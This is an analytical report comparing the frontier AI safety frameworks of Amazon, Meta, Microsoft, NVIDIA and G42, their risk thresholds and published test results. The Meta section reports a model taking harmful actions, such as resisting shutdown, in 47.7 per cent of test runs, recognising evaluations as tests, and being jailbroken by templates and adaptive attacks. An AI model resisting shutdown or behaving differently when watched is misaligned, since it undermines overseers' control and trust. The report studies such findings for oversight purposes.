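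The tests of automated AI research are harder to explain this way. Few of Amazon's customers probably asked whether Nova might replace the people who build frontier models, and Amazon did not raise the subject in its 2023 answer on managing more capable systems. The worry comes from the AI safety field. METR commented on the framework, built the benchmark and reviewed the results, so Amazon appears to have adopted the practice from METR.

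Amazon also began publishing more detail about its test results. In 2023 it gave only a conclusion, but in 2025 it disclosed that its model had answered 44 questions that experts thought it should refuse. The framework includes a promise to publish, so it is a plausible cause of the change, but other developers were publishing test results by then and Amazon may have followed them.

The best comparison would be with the first Nova models, which Amazon announced in December 2024, two months before the framework. If outside experts had already tested whether those models could help with CBRN weapons, the framework mostly documented existing work. The later reports include scores for Nova Pro, one of the earlier models, but only for comparison, and they do not indicate when Amazon ran the tests.

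On this evidence, the framework probably affected which risks Amazon tested for and how much it published more than whether it tested at all. It is unclear whether the Seoul commitments led Amazon to write the framework, since Amazon also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose definitions the framework borrows.

### After Nova

In the 2026 report, Amazon said it would publish safety reports on further Nova models as they became generally available. Amazon describes Nova 2 as a family of four models, and only Lite seems to have received such a report. The promise would not have covered a model that never left preview.

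In July 2026 Amazon began winding down most of its flagship Nova models, including Premier, and moved resources to a new frontier research group, according to a Business Insider story cited in Reuters' *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* adds that Amazon had closed its AGI Lab, which appears to be the San Francisco lab that the framework lists among the company's investments in safety research.

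The new group's first model, Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 and is a much harder case than Nova. In a software engineering test that Amazon (2026) ran itself, Ergo scored 65.4, compared with 55.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 80.8 for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon has also released the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute them.

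Much of the safety case for Nova rested on filters and monitoring that Amazon operates. People who run Ergo on their own machines can use it without either. Training a model to resist malicious fine-tuning, another safeguard in the framework, may still help. But Amazon cannot add a filter to copies it does not control, as it did for Nova after the radiological finding. Ergo's capabilities without safeguards therefore matter far more than Nova's did, and the Nova Premier tests measured such capabilities least well.

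It is unclear whether Amazon tested Ergo against its three thresholds before releasing it. Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier" model in its launch announcement, so it can hardly argue that the framework does not apply. In September it had publicly called for "rigorous testing" of AI (Reuters, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). A report may still appear, since the one on Nova 2.0 Lite came out in January 2026, some weeks after the model's release on 2 December (AIAL, *Nova 2 Lite*, 2026). Such a delay is tolerable for a model that Amazon hosts, but not for one whose weights are already public.

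## Meta: thresholds defined by outcomes, and an uneven record of reporting

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. It was then releasing its Llama language models with open weights, so it could not control copies of them, a problem Amazon later faced with Ergo. To address this, Meta based its test on what a model would add to the tools attackers already had. It largely replaced that test in April 2026, the day before it launched a new model, Muse Spark.

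### From a catastrophe back to a test

Every policy that METR studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds, and so does Amazon's. Meta (2025), in version 1.1 of its framework, starts instead with a list of catastrophic outcomes that it wants to prevent. For each outcome, it writes threat scenarios that describe how an attacker might cause it, and then works out which abilities a model would need in order to help.

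An outcome must meet four criteria for Meta to list it. It must be catastrophic, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta must be able to trace a plausible path to it and simulate part of that path. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody can already achieve it at that scale or cost with existing tools. Meta lists six outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons.

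Meta tests in two rounds. The first checks whether a model has the abilities a scenario requires, and if it lacks them, training continues. If it has them, further tests check whether it could carry out the scenario. Meta wrote that the science of evaluation was not yet developed enough to set firm numerical cut-offs, so senior staff make the final decision with advice from experts.

Meta justifies this approach by arguing that capabilities change quickly and can serve good or bad ends, while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. It wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives this some support in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), where it writes that thresholds based on outcomes link a model to the ultimate harm. But the Forum found capability thresholds more common in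 biosafety, and regards them as a good compromise because capabilities are easier to measure than risk itself.

### Moderate, high and critical

The table applies Meta's three levels, as defined in version 1.1, to two of the outcomes. The cyber outcome is a break-in, automated from start to finish, at a large company whose network follows best security practice. The biological outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario for that outcome, a small group becomes able to complete complex laboratory work successfully.

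| Level | Break-in at a company | Weapon made by a small group | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model gives the attackers no significant help | The model gives the group no significant help | Releases the model, with safeguards that depend on the test results |
| High | The model greatly improves key steps but cannot complete the attack | The model greatly improves key steps but cannot get the group through the work | Does not release it, limits access to a core research team and tries to reduce the risk to moderate |
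| Critical | The model completes an attack that would not happen without it, and safeguards cannot prevent this | The model gets the group through work it could not otherwise do, and safeguards cannot prevent this | Stops development and limits access to a few experts |

Development may pause only briefly when a model reaches the critical level. Meta first looks for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds a new scenario based on that barrier to the framework and tests again, and the model's risk level can drop to high. This is partly reasonable, because a group that has produced an agent still has to deliver it. But it also allows Meta to make the threshold harder to reach after a model has reached it. If no barrier remains, development stays on hold until Meta has identified adequate mitigations.

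### How "uniquely" changes the answer

A model must "uniquely enable" a scenario to reach the critical level. Meta defines this to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

In a hypothetical trial, twenty small groups attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure with textbooks and the internet, and all fail. Another twenty groups use Meta's model, and eight succeed. The model has made the scenario possible. If no safeguard can prevent that scenario, the model is critical and Meta stops work on it.

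Now suppose a rival has already released an open-weight model with which eight groups in twenty also succeed. Meta's model is as capable as before, but it is no longer critical, because the scenario would now occur without it. It probably isn't high either, because that level requires significant uplift. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including "existing AI models". Groups using the rival's model would succeed just as often, so there would be no uplift. Meta could rate its model moderate and release it. The framework might even stop covering the outcome, because it would no longer be net new.

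This reasoning makes sense for a single release. If anyone can download an equally helpful model, withholding a second one protects few people and denies everyone else its benefits. But it works badly as a rule for a whole industry, because only the first company to reach a dangerous ability has to stop, and every release makes the next one easier to justify. Meta also does not say whether help counts as available when a rival's model can give it but normally refuses.

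Meta also makes a mistake in its reasoning. It writes that if a model does not uniquely enable an essential step, that step "is still a barrier" to catastrophe. This is true if the model failed at the step, but if it succeeded and another model can do the same, the barrier is already gone.

Critics say that wording like this makes the thresholds nearly impossible to reach. They seem to be right about the critical level. A model has to carry out a whole scenario that no other tool makes possible, every mitigation has to fail, and Meta has to find no further barrier. The cyber scenario also assumes a fully patched target with state-of-the-art protection, although an attacker could do enormous damage to organisations with weaker defences.

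The criticism is too strong for the framework as a whole, because the high level is easier to reach and Meta could keep a model off the market without showing that it was unique. But the definition of high covers only models that do not enable a scenario, so a model that enables one, when other models do too, fits neither definition.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after the framework, and it is debatable whether the framework applied to it. The framework's introduction covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its list of definitions covers only models that exceed them. Under the definition, a model that only matched its rivals was exempt.

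The framework also required little reporting. Meta planned to keep sharing information in research papers and model cards, the short documents that accompany a release. It did not promise to publish a risk level or a set of results for each threat, so it could release Llama 4 without either and still follow its policy.

A year later, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* included scores for Llama 4 Maverick for comparison. Maverick scored 26.1 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, somewhat above the expert virologists' average. It scored 85.9 per cent on the multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, close to Muse Spark's 88.4, but only 64.7 per cent on correcting laboratory procedures, where Muse Spark scored 87.3.

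These scores do not place Maverick at any of Meta's levels or show what Meta tested before release. They appeared a year after Maverick's weights became public.

### A new rule on the eve of a launch

The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. Its test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, that is, be a material factor in it. Meta also changed the meaning of "net new" by comparing an outcome with what people could do *without* general-purpose AI, so an outcome can now be net new even if a rival's model already makes it possible. In the imaginary trial, eight successes would be compared with zero, and Meta's model would be rated high.

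Parts of the old rule remain. One of the two ways a model can reach the critical level still requires it to uniquely enable a scenario. The definition of an uplift study also still gives the comparison group access to existing AI models, so a study run that way could find little uplift from a dangerous model.

Other changes make the framework stricter. The target in the cyber scenario now has typical security for its kind, rather than the best available. The list of risks now includes loss of control. The framework also covers any new model likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing ones, and any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Meta can no longer exempt its best model on the grounds that other companies are further ahead, which the Seoul text arguably allows.

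The actions in the second framework sound weaker. "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations". The change is partly in the labels, because the first framework also aimed to bring a high-risk model down to moderate risk. The first framework let development resume once Meta had *identified* adequate mitigations, whereas the second requires Meta to have implemented and validated them. Still, the first made stopping the default, and a company under commercial pressure will probably find it easier to continue when the prescribed action is "Develop with Mitigations" rather than "Stop".

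The largest gain is in reporting. Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code of Practice, now promises a "preparedness report" with each frontier release. The report must give the model's risk level, the test results, the elicitation methods, the access evaluators had and the reasons for deploying. Meta also appended a change log, but it skips version 1.1 and so doesn't show what that revision changed.

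### The tests of Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark the next day, 8 April. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that the model had been extensively evaluated under the updated framework. Meta published the full report, more than 150 pages long, on 28 April. The framework requires publication only "in a timely manner", and a twenty-day delay may meet that requirement, but the public was using the model before outsiders could check the claim.

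Meta rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and moderate or lower after them. One of its two main reasons for the high rating was that the model far outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory skill, scoring 49.7 per cent on the virology test. Amazon did not comment on the same kind of result, so Meta took its evidence more seriously on this point.

The other reason was a set of 44 tasks that Meta built with the AI company Faculty. Each covers a step that would normally stop an attacker. Experts wrote a marking scheme for every task, and Meta called a model's answers at least "possibly enabling" if they averaged half the available points. The table shows the number of tasks on which each model reached that level. The Muse Spark version in this test had no refusal training, and the open-weight model is the strongest of three that Meta tested but did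 not name.

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Strongest open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Making and using chemical agents | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Making and using biological agents | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

The report's text lists Muse Spark's score on the biological tasks as 53 per cent, which is impossible with sixteen tasks, so the table uses the figure from Meta's chart.

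Muse Spark is a real case of the imaginary trial, because an open-weight model offered about as much help. Under the first framework, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark did not uniquely enable anything and added little uplift, which would have made it moderate risk. Under the second, it was high risk and needed safeguards. Meta does not make this comparison, but it is the best evidence that the new wording matters.

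The scores are rough. The open-weight model graded all the answers, including its own. The models had no tools or internet access, so Meta regards the results as a lower bound. The experts also disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attack, and Meta left those mistakes out of the published scores.

To reduce the risk, Meta relied partly on refusals. An example of an acceptable standard in its framework is refusing at least 80 per cent of a set of dangerous biology requests, and 40 per cent when users try known tricks to get round the safeguards. Meta AI, the assistant that runs on Muse Spark, refused 98 per cent of the plain requests and at least 92 per cent with every trick.

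Those tricks were fixed templates, though, such as hiding a request in a poem. Under the framework, testers should assume competent attackers with state-of-the-art methods. In a separate test, an AI attacker that adapted over several turns got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules 44.6 per cent of the time. This suggests that the templates were an easy test, but it does not show that weapons advice would get through, because the separate test covered many subjects besides biology and left out the assistant's extra safeguards. Meta says it may try adaptive attacks on the biology safeguards.

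An attacker refused by Meta AI could turn to another model, which is the part of Meta's original argument that still holds. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, refused only 21 and 13 per cent of the plain requests.

The cyber rating rests on firmer evidence. Under the framework, a model must face harder tests if it solves at least 75 per cent of simple hacking exercises of any one type, with ten attempts at each. Muse Spark passed that mark. Irregular, a security firm, then ran 27 single-skill challenges and ten full attacks on simulated networks, with twenty attempts at each. The model solved 19 of the 27 challenges but completed none of the full attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also concludes that the model could handle single steps but not chain them into a complete operation.

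The loss-of-control results are harder to trust. One of the framework's illustrative limits is that a model may take harmful actions in at most 50 per cent of runs of a test called Agentic Misalignment, which can show, for instance, whether a model resists being shut down. The limit applies only to models that have first shown certain abilities. Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took none. Meta published the limit one day before launching Muse Spark. It may have chosen the limit without looking at the score, but nobody outside the company can rule out that it set the limit to fit the score.

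Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Meta looked for this effect and found it in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch.

### Later versions

Meta has continued the practice for at least two later versions. For Muse Spark Contemplating, which has stronger reasoning, Meta published a separate report based on a subset of the tests. Meta kept the earlier safeguards and rated the deployed model's risk as moderate or lower.

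Muse Spark 1.1 was a bigger step because Meta also offered it to outside developers, who can connect it to their own tools. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity before safeguards. The model's success rate on Cybench, a set of forty hacking exercises, rose from 65.4 to 92.9 per cent, but it scored only 0.5 per cent on the full network attacks, compared with 26 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

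Meta treated its model as high-risk and added safeguards against cyber misuse, which it says reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower. Under the "uniquely" test, it could have argued that the model added no risk because GPT-5.5 was more capable.

The new report also records large improvements in behaviour. Harmful actions on the Agentic Misalignment test fell from 47.7 to 1.1 per cent. Successful attacks on the model's content rules fell to 0.5 per cent, but the starting point is unclear. The July report gives 25.2 per cent for the original Muse Spark on this test, where the April report gave 44.6. Meta may have changed the test between the two reports, in which case comparing the April figure with the new 0.5 per cent would exaggerate the improvement.

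## Microsoft and NVIDIA: two large suppliers with different kinds of framework

Microsoft and NVIDIA both supply AI to other businesses, but they wrote different kinds of framework. Microsoft's framework sets levels of dangerous capability, as Meta's does. NVIDIA adapted a procedure it already used for ordinary products. Its document came after the deadline but in time for METR (2025) to list it in March.

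### Microsoft's screening and deeper assessment

Microsoft writes that its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) has its "genesis" in the Seoul commitments. The framework covers AI help with CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations, as well as advanced autonomy, which means completing expert-level tasks alone, including AI research.

Microsoft tests in two stages. It first screens a model for "leading indicators", using benchmarks of six general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. Microsoft expects a model to become good at these before it becomes dangerous. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70 per cent, because a test that every model passes cannot reveal an improvement. Microsoft screens during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and then at least every six months.

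A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment, in which testers measure the dangerous capabilities directly. They try to get the model to perform as well as it can by fine-tuning it, improving its prompts or giving it tools. They should scale that effort to the resources a realistic attacker would have. Microsoft then gives the model one of four risk levels for each capability. The table shows the levels for CBRN weapons.

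| Level | What the model does | What Microsoft does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Does not answer questions about making or delivering a weapon, or answers with public information | Deploys under its ordinary AI rules |
| Medium | Gives "some assistance" that helps an expert with PhD-level training develop a known threat | Deploys under its ordinary AI rules |
| High | Gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert working on a novel threat, or to someone with, say, a science education working on a known one | Requires further review and mitigations |
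| Critical | Gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert working on a "highly dangerous" novel threat, or "significantly lowers the barriers" to a known one for a low-skilled person | Requires further review and mitigations |

The high and critical risk levels carry the same instruction and differ mainly in the security they require. A high-risk model needs protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders. A critical-risk model needs the strongest protection available, though Microsoft admits that even this is not yet good enough.

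Microsoft tests the model again with its safeguards in place and aims to release it only at low or medium risk. It promises to pause both development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough, whereas Amazon promises only to hold back deployment. Microsoft's high level also looks easier to reach than Amazon's threshold, which requires that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. But Microsoft doesn't define "meaningful", and it counts only what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, so a rival's release could lower a model's rating, as with Meta's first framework.

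A more basic flaw in the screening is that Microsoft can skip the deeper assessment for a model that only equals the best rival models, however much it might help with a weapon. Microsoft defines frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or performance beyond it in most of them, and such a model meets neither condition.

### Which models Microsoft has to test

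Microsoft sells many models that it did not make, including OpenAI's. Its 2025 framework refers to "Microsoft's most advanced AI models", but it is unclear whether these include models the company only hosts. Screening applies to any model that Microsoft's teams are optimising for frontier capabilities, any other model that the company expects may have them, and any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

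Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (revised February 2026) is clearer. It covers models Microsoft develops and other companies' models that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned, meaning that the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing used for the original model. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

So Microsoft can resell an OpenAI model unchanged without testing it under this framework. That is reasonable when the developer has its own framework, as OpenAI does. If the developer, like Mistral, has not published one, no published framework requires the model to be tested for dangerous capabilities, and the customer has to rely on Microsoft's general AI rules.

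Microsoft now uses legal criteria to decide which of its own models to screen. It screens any model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the RAISE Act is similar. The EU Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so for models Microsoft sells in Europe, its computing threshold for screening is in effect a tenth of what it was. But Microsoft has dropped its promise to screen any model it expects to be unusually capable.

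Microsoft also stopped promising to repeat the deeper assessment every six months. It now repeats the assessment when a deployed model's risk changes materially, for example because customers can now fine-tune it. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of tracked risks, but without thresholds, since it is still researching how to test for them. METR credited the earlier version with all nine elements it looks for in a framework.

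### NVIDIA's scores

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's procedure and says that the company has no frontier models under development. The paper counts a model as frontier only if it exceeds the most advanced existing models, as Meta's first framework did.

The procedure covers much more than frontier models, however. At the design stage, NVIDIA scores a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest score becomes the model's risk category. The table gives some of the examples.

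| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no particular industry | Object detection, machine translation | Answers requests through an interface |
| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education | Text generation, speech synthesis | Agent with predictable behaviour |
| 3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Agent with unpredictable behaviour |
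| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent under human oversight |
| 5 | None listed | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no approval from the user |

In the lowest categories, engineers only have to document their test results. Category 4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from a business unit leader. Category 5, which includes all frontier models, requires approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee.

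The detailed assessment gives each hazard a score between 1 and 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4 and each of the other values from 0.5 to 2, with higher values for hazards that are harder to detect or predict. The formula leaves out the number of people harmed. A hazard with a very low probability can therefore score at most 16 (1 × 4 × 4), even if it would kill thousands, and a frequent nuisance that comes and goes can score the same (4 × 2 × 2). This is a poor way to rank rare catastrophes, though it may work for comparing faults in a product. In NVIDIA's example, disinformation scores 49 before safeguards, which no combination of the listed values can produce.

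METR finds no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's document. NVIDIA gives its top capability score to a model whose abilities are broad and undefined, which describes the model's range but not how much it could help with an attack. NVIDIA lists cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation and large-scale discrimination among the hazards of frontier models, but doesn't state how much help with any of them would be too much.

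METR also finds that NVIDIA's framework has no conditions for halting deployment, no commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities and no schedule for evaluations. METR does credit NVIDIA with conditions for halting development, presumably because Simkin and colleagues mention mechanisms to pause development "when necessary".

NVIDIA's framework leaves out thresholds, which are central to the Seoul text, although the company very likely knew about them. Simkin and colleagues cite METR's comparison of frameworks, a paper on risk thresholds and another on coordinated pauses in development. Like Inflection, NVIDIA could reply that it has no frontier models, but thresholds are most useful if a company writes them before it has a model and a launch date to protect.

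### One hypothetical model under both frameworks

Suppose each company has built a general-purpose language model, pre-trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model is well ahead of rival models at software engineering. With its help, an IT student can find new flaws in a water utility's control system and chain them into a working attack. The company wants to sell access to the model through an interface.

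Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the amount of computing alone triggers the screening, and the jump in software engineering ability leads to the deeper assessment. The model is high-risk if it gives a "low-to-medium skilled actor" meaningful uplift in attacking critical infrastructure. Microsoft then has to tighten security, add safeguards and test again. Senior executives can approve the release once the risk is down to medium, but if the safeguards fail, Microsoft pauses development. The company also promises to publish the model's risk classification.

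NVIDIA would score the model 1 for intended use, 1 for autonomy and 5 for its undefined capabilities, which would put it in category 5. Only essential staff would have access to the weights while testing continued. NVIDIA might give the cyber hazard a medium probability (3), permanent and rapid effects (2 + 1), and a random pattern that is hard to detect (2 + 1). Multiplying the three scores gives 27. If filters cut the probability to very low (1), the result would fall to 9. The document gives the committee no basis for deciding whether 27 is too high or 9 is low enough.

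The committee might still refuse to release the model, but its decision would rest on its members' own judgement, and outsiders would have no published threshold to compare it with. NVIDIA could also use technical controls to limit the model to a well-defined use, such as scanning a customer's own code. That can lower the model to category 4, where a business unit's leader can approve it without the committee.

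NVIDIA's procedure has one advantage if the model only equals its rivals. Under its definition of frontier capabilities, Microsoft could then skip the deeper assessment, while NVIDIA would still send a model with broad, undefined capabilities to the committee. But this depends on how NVIDIA describes the model, because "text generation" scores only 2.

### Reported tests of Microsoft's and NVIDIA's own models

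In June 2026 Microsoft's AI division launched seven models developed in-house (Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine*). Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on its reasoning model, gives scores of 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and 97.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Microsoft's screening list includes both abilities, though the mathematics test is too easy to qualify under the 70 per cent rule. Developers routinely publish such scores to advertise a model, so these are weak evidence that Microsoft screened this one.

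The framework may not have required it to. The model has about 35 billion active parameters and trained on 33.55 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 7 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the EU's threshold. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, added more, so the total could be above or below the threshold.

The technical report has sections on internal safety evaluation and on red-teaming by Microsoft and by outsiders. Red-teaming can include questions about weapons or hacking, but it often only checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains no safety results and refers readers to the technical report. The card does not mention the framework or give a risk level, and its entry for an acceptable use policy is blank. By 12 August the model was in public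 preview, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026).

A smaller model that Microsoft released on 27 July 2026 did come with cyber tests. Its card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), describes a model that works inside MDASH, a security system that combines several models, to find and patch software flaws. Only approved customers can use it.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Result |
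|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Analysis of real software flaws, with the model working inside MDASH | 95.95%, up from 88.4% without it |
| CVEBench | Exploiting real flaws in web applications, with the model alone | 0.314 |
| ExploitGym | Writing exploits, with the model alone | 0 in all three categories |

Microsoft ran these tests on the release version, which includes safety training, so the zeros may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. The same could be true of low scores in Amazon's tests of Nova Premier. Microsoft also acknowledges that the model may do better inside MDASH than alone.

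Beyond these benchmarks, Microsoft's red team tested the model's ability to write malware and find flaws in critical infrastructure, ran automated attacks based on more than a million jailbreak conversations, and had security experts try to elicit stronger performance by hand. Microsoft describes the methods but not the results. An unnamed outside reviewer reported no "critical-severity" findings, which does not rule out serious findings rated just below critical.

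This is a dangerous-capability test by any reasonable definition, and Microsoft reported part of it. But the card contains no CBRN results, no risk level and no reference to the framework. Microsoft trained the model to forget material about weapons, and a CBRN test would have shown whether that worked. The red team called its benchmarks "leading indicators", which is the framework's term, and Microsoft cites the framework in its answers to the OECD reporting scheme that Amazon used. But even without a framework, a company selling an AI system that searches for software flaws has an obvious reason to test it for misuse.

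The MAI cards do not show what Microsoft tested in its small Phi models, and NVIDIA's framework does not show what NVIDIA tested in its Nemotron language models. The framework contains no test results. NVIDIA says it stores the results of its risk evaluations in model cards, so any for Nemotron should be there. The framework names one relevant benchmark, the multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge that Amazon and Meta used. NVIDIA's "highest-priority" check before release is Garak, a program that looks for ways to trick a model into misbehaving. Garak can reveal weak safeguards, but a model that passes could still be capable of helping with a serious attack.

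## G42: a framework written with outside help

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, helped to write it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also by SaferAI, gives the framework 24 per cent, the third-highest score of twelve, behind Anthropic (34) and OpenAI (33) and ahead of Google DeepMind (20).

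### Two thresholds

The framework has capability thresholds for biological weapons and for cyberattacks. METR reproduces the biological threshold, which a model can cross in either of two ways. One is "enabling an individual with only introductory biology experience in developing a biological weapon", for example through detailed advice. The other is helping to design "novel biological weapons with substantially greater potential for damage".

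This threshold looks easier to reach than Amazon's, which requires that a non-specialist be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. G42's wording requires only development and makes no comparison with other tools, so a model's help would seem to count even if a rival's model already offers it. But "enabling" is vague. G42 does not say whether it would be enough for a model to take a novice through half the steps, or through all of them with a one-in-ten chance of success. SaferAI also found the thresholds imprecise.

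G42's short descriptions of its cyber threshold don't quite match. In the framework's opening list, the threshold covers capabilities that "could facilitate cybersecurity threats", which might include writing a convincing phishing email. G42's web summary describes it as "enabling automated cyberattacks", which is much narrower. Unlike Microsoft and Meta, G42 doesn't specify the attacker's skill or the target in either description.

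The framework also mentions biological design tools, which are models that work with biological data such as protein sequences. G42 concedes that there is less research on testing these tools, but calls it "critical" to develop measures for them over time. The concern is sensible, since the company lists molecular biology among its interests. Amazon and Meta mostly tested for biological risk by asking a language model written questions, which would reveal little about a tool that designs proteins.

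When it announced the framework, G42 (2025) overstated its scope by claiming a third threshold, for "autonomous decision-making risks". The web summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions", and METR finds just the two thresholds. SaferAI found no plan for showing that a model capable of escaping human control would be safe.

### Safeguards and tests

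G42 has two sets of safeguard levels, one for how people use a model and one for keeping the model secure. The required level rises with the model's risk.

| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No significant security risk, so G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
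| 3 | Red-teaming, adversarial testing, release in phases | Encryption, access that needs several people's approval, a network that trusts no user by default |
| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

G42 requires access controls for any model above the first security level, so it can in effect publish the weights only of models it considers harmless. Meta's first framework, by contrast, allowed open release at moderate risk, a category that could include a model that matched a competitor's dangerous one.

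SaferAI gave G42 its highest score, 90 per cent, for defining what security must achieve at each level. G42 names the kinds of attacker that a level should stop. At one level, for instance, theft of the weights by criminals, terrorists or state-backed groups must be "highly unlikely". SaferAI found detailed deployment measures for the first three levels but not for the fourth and highest, where a company would need them most.

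G42 promises to test models throughout their lifecycle. At least once every six months, it will report the detailed results internally to its governance board and executive leadership committee. It also promises to publish an annual transparency report with "key safety insights and risk assessments", which could mean a table of scores or only general assurances.

METR and SaferAI describe the testing plan differently. METR checks each framework for nine elements, including conditions for halting development and a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities. It finds all nine in only six of the twelve frameworks, including G42's. SaferAI gave G42 at most 25 per cent for its commitment to halt, and found no justification that its testers would try as hard as a real attacker. The two findings are compatible because METR records only whether an element is present, which can take a single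 sentence, while SaferAI assesses how firm and specific it is.

The plan was also unfinished. G42 set out three phases, and the work for the first six months included "capability definitions" and setting up governance structures. If the phases began at publication, the second, when G42 planned to expand red-teaming exercises and monitoring, would have run until February 2026. The first annual transparency report would have been due around then. It is unclear whether G42 published one.

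### Governance

G42 ranks third because of its governance score. SaferAI weights four areas equally, and G42 scores 38 per cent in governance, against 12 for Google DeepMind. G42 averages about 20 per cent across the other three areas, behind Google DeepMind and Meta, which both average about 23.

The main provisions are these:

- A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees compliance and the response to incidents. SaferAI found no other company with a management committee dedicated to these risks.
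- Outside auditors check every year whether G42 has followed the framework, in addition to internal audits.
- Employees can report breaches anonymously.
- G42 shares information about threats with other companies, and gives the UAE government more detail than it gives the public.

The last of these closely follows the Seoul pledge, which calls for companies to share with their home governments what they withhold from everyone else. Few other companies promised this as firmly.

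The board is less independent than its name suggests. It is a committee of four G42 employees, not of the company's directors: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, leads the board. When G42 published the framework, he was also chief executive of Inception, the part of G42 that built its suite of safety tests, so he was in charge of judging the results of tests his own business had produced. An outside auditor could correct for this, provided they check the quality of the testing and not just whether it took place.

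A company may also score highly on governance because it is behind the frontier. SaferAI notes that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. An annual audit of dangerous-capability tests is a small burden in a year with no dangerous model. Google DeepMind has to write its promises knowing that a launch may soon depend on them. G42's provisions still have value, but they are easier for it to adopt than the same provisions would be for a leading lab.

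### Who helped, and why G42 wanted a framework

G42 credits "leading AI risk experts, including METR and SaferAI", with shaping the framework's governance and strategies for reducing risk. How much of the text either organisation drafted is not public.

G42 presented the framework as honouring the Seoul commitments and the declaration that governments had made at Bletchley. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, compared AI with electricity and added, "With such power comes responsibility." In the local press, *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* (Cabral, 2025) similarly described the aim as responsible development amid perceived risks. G42 also wanted credit for being among the first AI companies in the Middle East to have a comprehensive framework.

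A commercial motive also seems likely. The announcement lists Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as partners, all American and most of them chip makers. A Gulf company that works with American suppliers has reason to show that it can protect advanced technology from theft. This is a guess, but it would help explain why the security levels are the most carefully written part of the framework.

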